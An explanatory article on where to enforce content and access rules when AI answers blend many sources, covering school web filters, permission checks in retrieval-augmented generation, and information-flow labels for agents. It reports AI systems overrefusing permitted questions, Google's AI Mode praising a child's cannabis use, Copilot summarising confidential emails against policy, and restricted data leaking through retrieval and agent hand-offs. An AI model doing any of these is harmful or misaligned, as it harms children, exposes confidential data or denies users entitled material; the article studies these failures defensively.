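# Where to enforce content restrictions when AI answers blend many sources

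## Web filters, blended answers and the four places to enforce a rule

Parents, schools and employers often limit what other people may read on a computer. A school blocks gambling sites on its laptops, a parent turns on a filter for a child's tablet, and a company keeps its pay records away from most of its staff. Each is a "downstream party", meaning someone other than the developer of an AI system who sets rules for another person's use of it. Since the 1990s their usual tool has been the web filter, which relies on each web page having an address and more or less fixed text.

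An AI system's answer has no fixed web address. The system writes it on request from several retrieved pages and what the model learned in training, so the downstream party may have no single page to block. The rule then has to take effect inside the system, and where it does affects how much restricted material gets through, how much harmless material is blocked too, and whether anyone outside the company can check the enforcement.

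### How a web filter works

A web filter is software that checks each browser request against a set of rules. The broadest rules block a whole domain, such as a newspaper's site. Narrower rules block a single address, such as one article or video. Some filters instead scan a page's words and images as it loads and block content based on what they detect.

Schools rarely write these lists themselves. *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a 2024 investigation by The Markup, draws on records from 16 districts in 11 US states. Virtually all districts buy a filter from a company that sorts the web into categories, and choose which categories to block. The companies treat the list of sites in each category as proprietary, so districts don't know everything they are blocking. The 16 districts' filters logged over 1.9 billion blocks in a month, a count that includes single page elements such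 as ads. In Forsyth County, Georgia, they blocked individual YouTube videos, including a clip of Picasso painting. Blocking a whole domain does broader damage. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* describes a Spanish lesson in California built on links to the broadcaster Telemundo. Every link led to a picture of a padlock because the school had blocked the entire site.

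US law requires far less than this. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 applies to schools and libraries that receive federal discounts on internet service, known as E-rate. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules require them to certify that they block pictures that are obscene, child pornography or, on computers that minors use, harmful to minors. Schools must also monitor minors' online activity and teach them about appropriate behaviour online. USAC, which administers E-rate, describes the blocking duty as applying to "visual depictions" and defines a minor as anyone under 17.

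That duty does not cover text, whether a website or an AI system produced it, so a school that wants to block a written paragraph on betting does so under its own policy. A school that fails to filter out pornography can lose its discount, but, as The Markup points out, the Act names no penalty for blocking too much.

Overblocking, the refusal or removal of material that a rule permits, is common under these incentives. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, of 1,316 US high school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. Of the teachers, 97% said their school filters online content. At schools with filters, 71% of teachers and 68% of students said that students had been blocked from something they needed for an assignment, and 46% of students said this had happened at least three times in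 the school year. The filters also failed to stop access, as 62% of students said they had used a workaround. These figures rest on respondents' memories rather than logs, and on their own judgement of what was "needed". Still, teachers have less reason than students to exaggerate, and the two groups reported blocked assignment material at nearly the same rate.

Some schools have extended the all-or-nothing approach to AI. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's slides for *Out of Step* (2025), 35% of teachers said in mid-2024 that their school blocked ChatGPT or similar tools for schoolwork. An address list can do little more than block or allow a whole chatbot, because the chatbot can produce unsuitable text "without that content ever existing on a classifiable domain", according to *Real Time Content Filtering in a World of Generative AI* by SWGfL, a British online-safety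 charity. SWGfL compares the address list to a sensor on a door and live inspection of content to a motion detector inside the room. Since October 2024, government guidance for England has told schools to find out whether their filter can inspect content live.

### Three rules and one question

Suppose a school bars one betting website by name, a parent bars betting advice from any source, and an employer restricts its salary file to the personnel office. A pupil subject to the first two rules then asks an AI system, "How do betting odds work, and which bets pay best?"

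The school and the employer have each made a source rule, which restricts where material comes from. The parent has made a content rule, which restricts what the text says, whatever its source. The same sentence can break one and satisfy the other. For example, the school's rule allows an encyclopedia's explanation of odds even if it ends with a betting tip, and the parent's rule allows the betting website's page about its own history.

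Half of the pupil's question is arithmetic that a maths teacher could set as an exercise. A bet at decimal odds of 4.00 returns four times the stake if it wins, so such bets break even over time if one in four wins. If a bookmaker offers 1.90 on each side of an even match, the odds imply a chance of 1/1.90, or 52.6%, for each side. The two chances add up to 105.3%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. The other half of the question asks for advice. The parent's rule has to separate the two in the answer, and where to divide them is not always obvious. For example, "On average, none of them pays" is a kind of advice, but this parent would probably like the child to read it.

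### What happens to the sources on the way to an answer

The path begins before the pupil types anything, when a developer trains the model on a vast body of text. The model predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to reduce the error. Suppose the text included the betting website's guide to odds, along with textbooks, forum posts and newspaper columns on the same subject. All of them shifted the same weights. The trained model can explain odds without a document in its input, using what is called parametric knowledge. There is no list of which page contributed what to this knowledge, so the school's rule has no identifiable source to act on.

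Many systems then use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for documents related to the question and put passages from them in the model's input before it answers. Each passage still has a web address at this point, so the school's rule can work as it does in a web filter, by dropping whatever came from the barred domain. The rule will miss copies, such as a news article that reprints the website's tips, because the article has the news site's address.

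Next the system joins the instructions, the conversation and the retrieved passages into one sequence. This sequence is the context, all the text the model receives for one answer. The system may write an address beside each passage, but from this point the address is only more text, and nothing forces the model to keep it with its passage.

The next stage is generation, where the retrieved pages also lose their separate identity. The model produces the answer one word or piece of a word at a time, computing each from both the context and the weights. A sentence about the bookmaker's margin might rest on two retrieved passages, on parametric knowledge, or on both, and it would read the same in every case.

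The finished answer reaches the pupil's browser from the AI provider's domain. A domain filter on the school network can check only that domain against its list, so it must either allow or block the whole service.

The same thing happens to a salary file if the employer connects it to an office assistant. A figure enters the context beside a file name and appears in the answer without it. If the reader works outside the personnel office, this is leakage, meaning that restricted material has reached someone the rule was meant to keep it from.

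### Google Search as the everyday case

Most pupils see blended answers in an ordinary search. Google's AI Overview is a generated summary above the list of results, and AI Mode is a chatbot on the same page. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports on 2,624 test interactions between May 19 and July 1, 2026, in its assessment *Google Search*. The testers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, with Google's explicit-content filter, SafeSearch, switched on.

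Both features use RAG and cite their sources, but the step that combines and paraphrases the retrieved pages can also mix in training data, and the reader can't tell which is which. A citation therefore shows only that, in Common Sense Media's words, "this document was among those the system consulted". The average response had 7.71 citations. Of the more than 2,100 citations that the testers audited, 29% led to user-generated platforms such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, in the same format as links to universities or government agencies. The links also don't reliably show whether an answer follows a source rule. An answer that doesn't link to the barred betting website may still contain its material, from training data or a copy on another site, and an answer that does link to it may not use any of its material.

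When testers asked identical history questions again, 43% of the repeats differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. A teacher can open a web page before class and be fairly confident that pupils will see the same text, but can't check AI answers this way.

Common Sense Media gave AI Overview and AI Mode its lowest rating, mainly for how they handled children in danger. Each feature was tested on 214 prompts that called for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overview gave one in 58% of cases and AI Mode in 77%. SafeSearch filters explicit material but does not set rules for what a generated answer may tell a child. It was on throughout the tests, and AI Mode still congratulated the 11-year-old's account on celebrating with cannabis.

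Google disputes the findings. Klein (2026), in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*, reports that the company could not replicate many of the results and called the queries "ambiguous and contrived". This objection concerns how often the answers go wrong. It does not address the account of what a citation means, or the complaint that parents and schools could not switch the AI features off. On control, Google replied that parents can turn Search off altogether. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* also found no documented parental setting that removes the generated answers and keeps the ordinary results.

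In November 2026 Google applied the same logic to schools. It will turn off Search and its AI tools together for school pupils' accounts until an administrator turns them on, so a school that refuses the AI loses Search (Associated Press, *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject*, 2026). Google's head of education said, "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (quoted in McNeal, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, 2026).

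Los Angeles found a way round this, at least for now. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that the district, which has half a million students, disabled AI Overview on school-issued devices, probably with a third-party tool. The block removes every generated summary, on photosynthesis as well as betting, and can't be limited to one website or subject.

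### Four enforcement points

The system has to apply finer rules at some stage in handling a question. That stage is called the enforcement point, and the four candidates are retrieval, training, the prompt and the output.

A rule enforced at retrieval keeps barred documents out of the model's context. It suits the school and the employer because documents at that stage still have addresses and file names to filter by. It doesn't affect parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training, so a model that can't retrieve the betting website can still explain odds and recommend bets. To remove that ability, a developer has to change the training data or alter the model afterwards.

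The prompt is the easiest place to put a rule. Whoever deploys the model writes "do not give betting advice" into the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, and relies on the model to comply. An output filter is a separate program or model that checks the answer before the reader sees it. It covers text from every source, as the parent wants, but it checks only the wording, so it cannot determine whether a sentence about margins came from the barred website or from a textbook.

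Not everyone can enforce a rule at all of these points. Only the developer controls training. An employer that runs its own assistant can decide what the assistant retrieves and what its system prompt contains, but a parent can usually change only the settings the provider offers.

Enforcing a rule at any of the four places also depends on identifying whose rules apply to the user. A personnel officer and an engineer may ask the same question about pay, and their employer wants them to get different answers. A pupil using a school laptop at home is subject to both the school's rules and the parent's. If the pupil uses a friend's phone, the system may have no sign of either. A signed-in account, a managed device or the network can show whose rules apply, and some providers estimate a user's age.

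The link between a search and the user's account is easy to lose. According to Google's help page *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, administrators can set the service separately for each department or group, and people whose service is off can still use AI Overviews, much as if they had signed out. Turning the service off therefore breaks that link but leaves the generated answers in place. Knowing who the user is also doesn't help if the product has only one set of rules. Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference between what Google's features gave the 11-year-old's account and the 15-year-old's.

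## Restricting what the system may retrieve

Once a system knows whose rules apply to a user, it can keep barred passages out of the model's context. In test archives with accurate labels, researchers have kept all restricted passages from reaching the model. Some get through when labels are missing or wrong, and few labels on the open web are more specific than a website's category.

### How a passage gets into the context

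Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because a whole file usually covers too many subjects to match one question well. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system stores the vectors in an index, along with the name of each source document and any labels, which are tags that record who may see a piece of data or what a system may do with it.

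When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The system scores the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's, ranks them and copies the best few into the context. The score measures only relevance, so a salary table scores high for a question about salaries even if the person asking isn't allowed to see it.

Labels usually cover whole documents, and each passage inherits its document's label. This works badly when only part of a document is sensitive. Suppose the minutes of a management meeting contain nine paragraphs on office repairs and one on a colleague's pay rise. If the employer restricts the minutes, staff can't get answers about the repairs, and if it doesn't, they can find out about the pay rise. Labelling each paragraph separately solves the problem but takes ten decisions instead of one.

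Access controls need to cover the vectors as well as the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that attackers who obtain the vectors can recover the approximate content of the passages. This risk comes far more from people who can reach the database than from ordinary readers typing questions.

### Three places for a permission check

The employer can build the restriction into the index. The personnel office searches an index that includes the salary file, and everyone else searches one that doesn't. The engineer's search can't return a salary passage because the index it uses contains none. Many vector databases support this by dividing their contents among "tenants", which are customers or departments that share the software but not each other's data. The drawback is that shared documents, such as the staff handbook, have to be in both indexes, and someone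 has to update both copies when they change.

With a single shared index, the system can check permission either before or after it ranks the passages. Filtering before ranking works like this:

1. Identify the user and look up which documents that user may read.
2. Set aside every passage from any other document.
3. Score the remaining passages against the question.
4. Put the best *k* passages in the context.

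Filtering after ranking reverses the order:

1. Score all the passages in the index against the question.
2. Fetch the best *n*.
3. Ask the permission system about each one, and drop those the user may not read.
4. Put up to *k* of the remaining passages in the context.

The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, describes filtering results after the search as the most common approach and recommends it when the search returns a manageable number of candidates.

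Suppose the engineer asks, "How does the company set pay for senior engineers?" and the context has room for three passages. The table shows the six best matches, with invented scores.

| Rank | Passage | Score | May the engineer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary file: senior engineers | 0.91 | No |
| 2 | Salary file: team leaders | 0.88 | No |
| 3 | Staff handbook: pay bands | 0.84 | Yes |
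| 4 | Salary file: bonuses | 0.80 | No |
| 5 | Staff handbook: annual review | 0.77 | Yes |
| 6 | Job advert with a pay range | 0.71 | Yes |

If the system filters before ranking, it removes the three salary passages and the model gets both handbook passages and the job advert. If it fetches the top three and filters afterwards, it removes two of them and the model gets only the passage on pay bands. Neither version leaks anything, but the second gives the engineer a less complete answer. When a personnel officer asks the same question, the model gets the top three passages either way.

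The system can make up the shortfall by fetching more passages than it needs. If the context has room for *k* passages and *b* barred passages rank above the *k*th permitted one, the system has to fetch at least *k* + *b*, which here is 3 + 3 = 6. Because *b* varies with the user and the question, nobody can set the right number in advance. A setting that suits most staff may yield too few passages for a new recruit with access to very little, and the shortfall is greatest for questions close to a restricted subject.

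Filtering first avoids this but requires permissions that are up to date when the search runs. Some systems copy permissions into the index to make the search fast. If a nightly job does the copying, someone who left the personnel office this morning can search the salary file until tonight. A filter that checks each fetched passage against the permission system doesn't have this delay.

### What the tests measured

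*Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies on protecting RAG systems (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that filtering after ranking "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". The figure comes from Rohith Namboothiri's 2026 paper *Authorization-First Retrieval*. The survey's results table describes it more precisely as the rate at which the search retrieved unauthorised passages. By that measure, the engineer's search above counts as a failure because it fetched two salary passages, even though the filter dropped both before the model saw them. The table also gives lower figures, 41.3% and 29.5%, for answers in which keyword matching found restricted material, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of leakage. Namboothiri's alternative, which checks permission first, reduced all these figures to zero.

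Fetching a barred passage does harm if something reads it before the filter runs. According to Liu's *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Namboothiri argues that in systems where several AI agents share the work, the permission check has to come before any learned component. Otherwise, one agent might summarise the fetched salary passages for another, and a later filter would receive new text with no file name on it.

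*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two database designs using 50,000 documents divided among 20 tenants. In the first, the software searched the vectors, looked up the documents' details in a separate table and combined the results in its own code. In the second, a single database query selected the passages that the user was permitted to see and ranked only those. Over 1,000 queries, the first design leaked another tenant's documents twice (0.2%), and the second never did.

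Budigi and Sirigiri simulated programming mistakes in the filter, so the 0.2% depends on which mistakes they chose to model and doesn't estimate how often companies leak data. They describe the single query as "correct by construction", which is a little generous because the conditions on tenant and user in their printed example are part of the query, and a programmer could leave them out of the next one. Row-level security, a database feature that attaches the rule to the table itself, removes that risk by applying the rule to every query from an ordinary account.

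The safer design was also faster, taking 0.46 milliseconds for a typical query restricted by tenant and subject category, compared with 1.77 for the split design. But Budigi and Sirigiri don't recommend a single database for archives of hundreds of millions of documents. For archives that large, they propose keeping older material in a specialised vector database.

The size of the improvement in such studies depends heavily on the starting point. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, also studied tenants who share one system. According to the survey's table, 80% of their attempts to reach another tenant's data returned at least one unauthorised passage before they added the permission check, and none did afterwards. The drop from 80% doesn't make theirs the better filter, because their starting point was far leakier than Budigi and Sirigiri's, where the filter worked nearly every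 time.

### Does the filter cost useful answers?

Liu's own study tested whether a permission check hides material that the user is entitled to see. It concerns a personal assistant that stores facts from its owner's conversations with various people. Each fact is labeled with a list of who was present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the fact only in a conversation where everyone present is on that list. If it can't identify who is present, it uses only public facts.

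Liu generated 10,000 artificial conversation histories and examined the exact context that each design assembled from them. A search by relevance alone put forbidden facts into 82,266 of its 100,000 contexts. Two designs that filtered before ranking put none into their combined 200,000 contexts. Those designs exclude any fact whose label doesn't match, so the test mainly confirms that the programs worked as intended.

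The filter raised recall, the share of the relevant and permitted evidence that made it into the top five results, from 0.674 to 0.972 by removing forbidden facts that had been taking up places in the ranking. On one type of question, the unfiltered search's recall fell from 0.974 with no competing similar facts about other people to 0.616 with eight, while the filtered designs stayed at 0.974.

Filtering after ranking did just as well here, with no forbidden facts in the context and the same recall of 0.972. It fetched 20 facts to fill five places. At most eight facts were competing, so by the formula above it needed to fetch only 13. A real archive could easily contain more than eight salary passages relevant to a question about pay.

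Keeping a separate memory for each conversation also let nothing forbidden through, but recall fell to 0.740. If Bob hears something in a group meeting, the assistant should be able to use it when it next talks to Bob alone, and separate memories prevent that. A company that gives each team its own index loses recall in the same way unless it copies every shared document into the index of each team allowed to see it.

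Forbidden facts in the context seldom led to the most obvious error, which is answering with a fact about the wrong person. The unfiltered design did this in 7 of 9,984 cases, and the filtered designs never did. Forbidden facts might also affect answers in ways this count leaves out, so the exposure wasn't necessarily harmless.

These findings may not fully apply to an office, because the histories came from one generator and the search matched keywords, whereas most large archives use approximate vector indexes. These indexes save time by comparing the question with only some of the vectors, and Liu notes that filters can disrupt their recall. The guarantee also assumes that the system has identified everyone correctly and checks permission on every route into the context. For example, a search may return a permitted project page that links to a restricted budget, so the system has to check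 permission again before it follows the link.

### Questions that are only partly permitted

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can lead to a misleading answer. Suppose the engineer asks, "Do senior engineers here earn what the handbook promises?" The engineer may read the handbook but not the salary file. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with assistants that query company databases, gives three options for such a question. The system can refuse it, answer the permitted part and explain that it has left something out, or ask the user to narrow the question. Refusing is overblocking, since the engineer is entitled to know what the handbook says.

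A system may also answer from the handbook alone and not mention the gap. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) measures this failure with 72 tasks covering company due diligence, compliance audits and security incidents. In each, the access control can work correctly while the answer looks complete but lacks important evidence. An auditor who reads "no problems found" may not realise that the assistant could not open half the files.

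Explaining the gap can also reveal that a restricted document exists. If an assistant asks, "Do you mean the March redundancy plan or the April one?", staff can infer from the titles alone that redundancies are being considered. *Beyond Document Retrieval* therefore calls for a permission check before the system runs the query and another before it shows such a list. It also allows for checks on single fields, so that an engineer could look up a colleague's job title but not their pay.

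### Missing labels, wrong labels and ignored labels

The zeros in these studies depend on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues tested what happens without them, using 192 documents and four small language models. With accurate labels, their filter kept every barred document out of the context. They then gave the filter incomplete labels and compared two ways of handling unlabelled documents.

A system that "fails open" treats an unlabelled document as permitted. In this test, 12.5% of the barred documents got through, and the models copied a run of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the barred source in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. A system that "fails closed" treats an unlabelled document as barred. No barred documents got through, but the quality of answers to ordinary questions fell slightly because the system also blocked harmless documents that nobody had labelled. On a scale from 0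 to 1, quality fell from between 0.250 and 0.369, depending on the model, to between 0.226 and 0.349.

Failing closed does not protect a document that has the wrong label. If someone marks the salary file as open to all staff, the filter will find a label and let all staff retrieve the file. In the same test, wrong labels also let 12.5% of the barred documents through.

A correct label protects content only if the software enforces it. In January and February 2026, a fault caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, to summarise emails labelled confidential despite a policy that excluded them. Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

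That reply addresses only who may see the emails, but a label can also control what the assistant may do with them. On Microsoft's account, the access rule held. The rule on the assistant's use of the emails failed. A company might have good reasons for that rule even when the reader is entitled to open the email. For example, it may not want confidential text in a summary that someone then pastes into a wider discussion. Testing only whether the user can open a document would not have caught the fault.

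### Letting a model judge permissions

Labelling is tedious, and companies change their teams and projects faster than they update their labels. One response is to let a language model decide what a user may see. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a move from permissions that depend only on a user's role to permissions that also depend on what the user seems to want, the situation and how sensitive the retrieved material is.

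*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) makes a strong argument against handing this decision to a model. It argues that permission checks should be deterministic, meaning the same request always gets the same decision, and should stay outside the language model. On this view, AI can help people draft and review the rules, but people remain responsible for them, and ordinary software enforces them.

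Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *ARBITER*. Real company data is rarely public, so they used *Dungeons & Dragons*, a game in which wizards, clerics and other characters can cast different spells. The archive held 603 spell descriptions, each tagged with the characters who may use it. Of the 389 test questions, the system was supposed to refuse 261 and answer 128. A fixed filter compared the user's role with the tags. ARBITER gave a language model a written description of the role and had it judge both the question and the finished answer. It also added the role to the search.

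The fixed filter scored an F1 of 0.93 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the answers. ARBITER scored 0.89 with its best model and 0.83 with its worst. Without a filter, scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.43. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of refusals that were right, and *R* is recall, here the share of forbidden questions that the system refused.

The 0.04 gap reflects a large difference in how many forbidden questions got through. With its best model, ARBITER had a recall of 0.91, so it let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions. That is more than four times as many as the fixed filter, which had a recall of 0.98 with the same model and let through about five. Their precision was closer, at 0.87 for ARBITER and 0.89 for the fixed filter. These figures imply that ARBITER wrongly refused about 35 of the 128 permitted questions and the fixed filter about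 32, roughly a quarter in each case.

Some of the fixed filter's errors had nothing to do with permissions. The search sometimes discarded a relevant spell because its similarity score was too low, and the model sometimes answered from its own knowledge of the game, which no retrieval filter can prevent. Fixed rules also had an advantage in the comparison because every spell was correctly tagged, while ARBITER is meant for organisations whose archives are not so reliably tagged. Even so, Lorenzo and colleagues say ARBITER's performance has to improve before companies can deploy it.

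Filters that screen the user's question are also sensitive to its wording. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a filter meant to keep confidential company questions from reaching outside models. It caught 99% of them in the main test, but only 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

Privacy Conductor uses a model at an earlier stage, to label documents in place of a human. This seems a better place for it, because a fixed filter can then enforce the labels, and someone can check them for mistakes before any user asks a question. The drawback is that if the model labels the salary file as open, it stays open to everyone until somebody notices. For an archive with a few obviously sensitive files, an employer could let the model label most documents and have a person check the pay records, medical notes and legal advice.

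### Why the open web is harder

Retrieval is easier to restrict in a company archive than on the open web. The archive's owner knows that the salary file is sensitive, and the file system already records who can open it. When a school wants to restrict an AI system's web searches, the search provider runs the index, and the pages belong to millions of people who rarely label them as suitable for a 12-year-old.

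The closest thing to a label is the category that a web-filter company gives to a whole site. Site categories were already crude for filtering web pages, and they are cruder for filtering passages. Common Sense Media found that Google's AI answers often cite user-generated platforms. A single category for YouTube, for example, has to cover betting tips, maths lessons and a clip of Picasso painting.

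The school can still choose how to treat sites that nobody has categorised. If the system fails closed, it searches only an approved list, which might suit a class project on volcanoes but would leave out most of what an older pupil needs. If it fails open, every new or obscure betting site is available until someone categorises it. In the survey's test, an eighth of the barred documents got through because they lacked labels, and on the web far more than an eighth of all passages lack a label of their own.

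A source rule misses copies of barred material, and these are also harder to deal with on the web than in a company archive. An employer can at least search its archive for copies, such as three rows of the salary file pasted into an email, and label them, but nobody can do that for the whole web.

Filtering before ranking can even move such copies up the results. When the system dropped the salary passages from the engineer's search, it replaced them with the next best matches, the staff handbook and a job advert, which were harmless. If a pupil asks which bets pay best and the system drops the barred site, the next best matches on the web are likely to be other pages of betting tips. The context then complies with the school's source rule but breaks the parent's content rule.

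To enforce the parent's rule at retrieval, a program would have to read each passage and judge whether it gives betting advice. It would wrongly block some passages and wrongly allow others, as ARBITER did, and it would have to work with much less orderly material than a list of spells. Even if it judged every passage correctly, the system could still give betting advice. One page might list the odds for Saturday's match and another the teams' recent results. Neither advises anyone to bet, so the filter would allow both, and a model that reads them can work out which team looks underpriced and recommend it.

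## Carrying a source's restrictions into the generated text

A permission check at retrieval controls what the person asking may read, but not where the answer goes next. Suppose a personnel officer asks the company's AI assistant how pay is set for senior engineers. The assistant may use the salary file because the officer is entitled to read it. If the officer then tells the assistant to post the answer in the engineering team's chat, the text appears there without the file's name or restriction.

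Information-flow control attaches a label to each input and passes the label on to whatever the system makes from that input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares an ordinary access check to a gate that only allows or denies access, whereas information-flow control follows data through the whole system. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976, long before language models.

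### How labels combine

The simplest label for confidential material is the set of people who may read it. If the system produces an answer *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *R* stands for the permitted readers, the rule is

*R*(*y*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ).

Only people who may read every input may read the answer, so the answer's list of permitted readers is the intersection of the inputs' lists. Suppose Ana and Ben may read the salary file, Ben and Chloe may read a legal memo about a pay dispute, and all staff may read the handbook. If an answer draws on all three, only Ben may read it.

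The rule counts every input that could have influenced the answer, whether or not it did. In a language model, that means everything in the context, since any word of the input can affect any word of the output.

Under this rule, people can always read the answers to their own questions, provided the system retrieved only what they may read, because they belong to every set in the intersection. However, they lose the freedom to pass those answers on. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that a system can restrict retrieval instead if it knows in advance who will read the output, as when a pupil asks a school chatbot a question. Labels become useful when the system doesn't know who the readers will be, for example when a teacher researches gambling harm on sites that pupils can't visit and then asks the assistant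 for a class handout.

### A planner that tracks labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this rule into a planner, the program that decides whether an AI agent should next query the model, use a tool or finish. Their basic version uses taint tracking, which means that a restricted input "taints" everything made from it:

1. Label the user's request, normally as public and trusted.
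2. Add each new message or tool result to the conversation, and combine its label with the conversation's.
3. Send the conversation to the model, and give the reply the combined label.
4. If the reply asks for a tool, such as one that posts a message, check the labels against the policy before running it.
5. Label the tool's result with the combined labels of the request and of any stored data the tool could read, and return to step 2.

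In the pay example, the conversation starts public. Once the salary file enters it, only the personnel office may read what follows. The policy allows a message to go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader, so the planner does not post in the engineers' chat. Ordinary software makes this decision, and the model can't override it.

In their example policies, Costa and colleagues check tool calls and treat the reply on the user's own screen as harmless, although their design allows a check there too. *SPA* (2026) does check the reply when it is displayed, comparing each item with the display policy and redacting only those that fail.

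The full version of Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, is designed to keep the conversation from taking on new restrictions. When a tool returns something more restricted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it under a name and gives the model only the name. The model can then have three emails forwarded to a colleague without reading them. If the task requires reading, a separate model with no tools can process the stored text and save its result under another name.

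The guarantee covers direct flows, in which restricted data ends up in a message or a file. It does not cover what people can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent books a lawyer only when it finds a complaint in someone's file, anyone who can see the booking learns about the complaint. Noninterference, the stricter standard, requires that changing the restricted data does not change what an unauthorised person sees. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, since it would practically forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has opened a restricted file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version for programs that call language models, in which the restricted data must not change the probabilities of what an outsider sees. The proof does not cover what someone might learn from whether the program finishes.

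Enforcement reduces the number of tasks completed, even for direct flows. Costa and colleagues ran both planners with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, policy enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
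| FIDES, no policy | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted no successful attacks in the benchmark against either planner when the policy was enforced. Most of the lost tasks involved labels for trust, which record whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. The table therefore shows how quickly labels get in the way of work as they spread, but an employer can't use it to estimate how many answers about pay would become unshareable. FIDES also lost some tasks because GPT-4o mixed up the stored names. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better still.

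### Label creep

Labels only get stricter as they combine, which researchers call label creep. Suppose 5% of the passages in an archive are restricted and each answer draws on ten passages chosen independently. The chance that all ten are unrestricted is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of answers become restricted. If a conversation runs to five questions and the system keeps all 50 passages in the context, the chance that the fifth answer is restricted rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

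In real searches, restricted passages tend to appear together rather than independently. A question about pay may bring up four and a question about parking none, so with the same 5% of passages restricted, fewer answers would contain at least one, and those answers would be concentrated in a few subjects. For an employer this is better than having 40% of answers restricted at random, although staff who work on those subjects could share almost none of the answers they get.

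Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far a better arrangement of agents can slow label creep. They simulated teams of agents without running any language model. Each task was a random set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which needed the results of others. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, and an agent that received it kept it for good. The measure of loss was

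loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label ÷ all tool calls.

In the ideal arrangement, every agent passes its results straight to the agent that needs them. With five agents and four sensitive calls, a star, where everything goes through a central agent, lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal, a hierarchy about 4 more, and a ring about 3 more. A full mesh, which links every pair of agents, did as well as the ideal because no agent had to handle a message meant for another.

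Adding agents reduced the loss too, since each had a smaller share of the work to taint, but it also creates more links that someone has to monitor. A mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped in every arrangement. For example, an office could have one agent do all the payroll work and nothing else.

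None of this eliminated the loss, even in the ideal arrangement. An agent that needs a salary figure to do its job has to receive it, and the figure's label then covers everything the agent produces and every agent that uses the results. Gregory and colleagues conclude that some way of removing labels is necessary. Their measure probably overstates the practical damage, because it counts calls made under a sensitive label rather than calls that a policy would refuse. A payroll agent that reports only to the personnel office, for example, loses nothing by being restricted.

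### Dropping the labels of inputs that made no difference

Siddiqui and colleagues propose keeping only the labels of documents that the answer needed. The system first answers from the full context. It then removes all documents more restricted than a looser label, such as those that only the personnel office may read, and computes how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the rest.

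The test uses perplexity, which is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word. Perplexity is 1 if every word had a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. Suppose the model gave each word of an answer a probability of 0.80 with the salary file in the context, so perplexity was 1.25. If each probability falls to 0.75 without the file, perplexity rises to 1.33. This increase of 0.08 is below the tolerance of 0.2 used in one experiment, so the system can drop the file's label. If each probability falls to 0.50 instead, perplexity rises to 2.00 and the label stays.

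This test can be wrong, so the system doesn't release the original answer. It runs the model again with only the permitted documents and releases the new answer. A mistake in the test can make the answer worse, but it can't put text from the salary file into it. This guarantee depends on the rerun and on correct input labels, not on the accuracy of the influence estimate. The choice of label still depends slightly on the file, because it came from a comparison that included the file, so a reader who sees the looser label could infer that the file added little.

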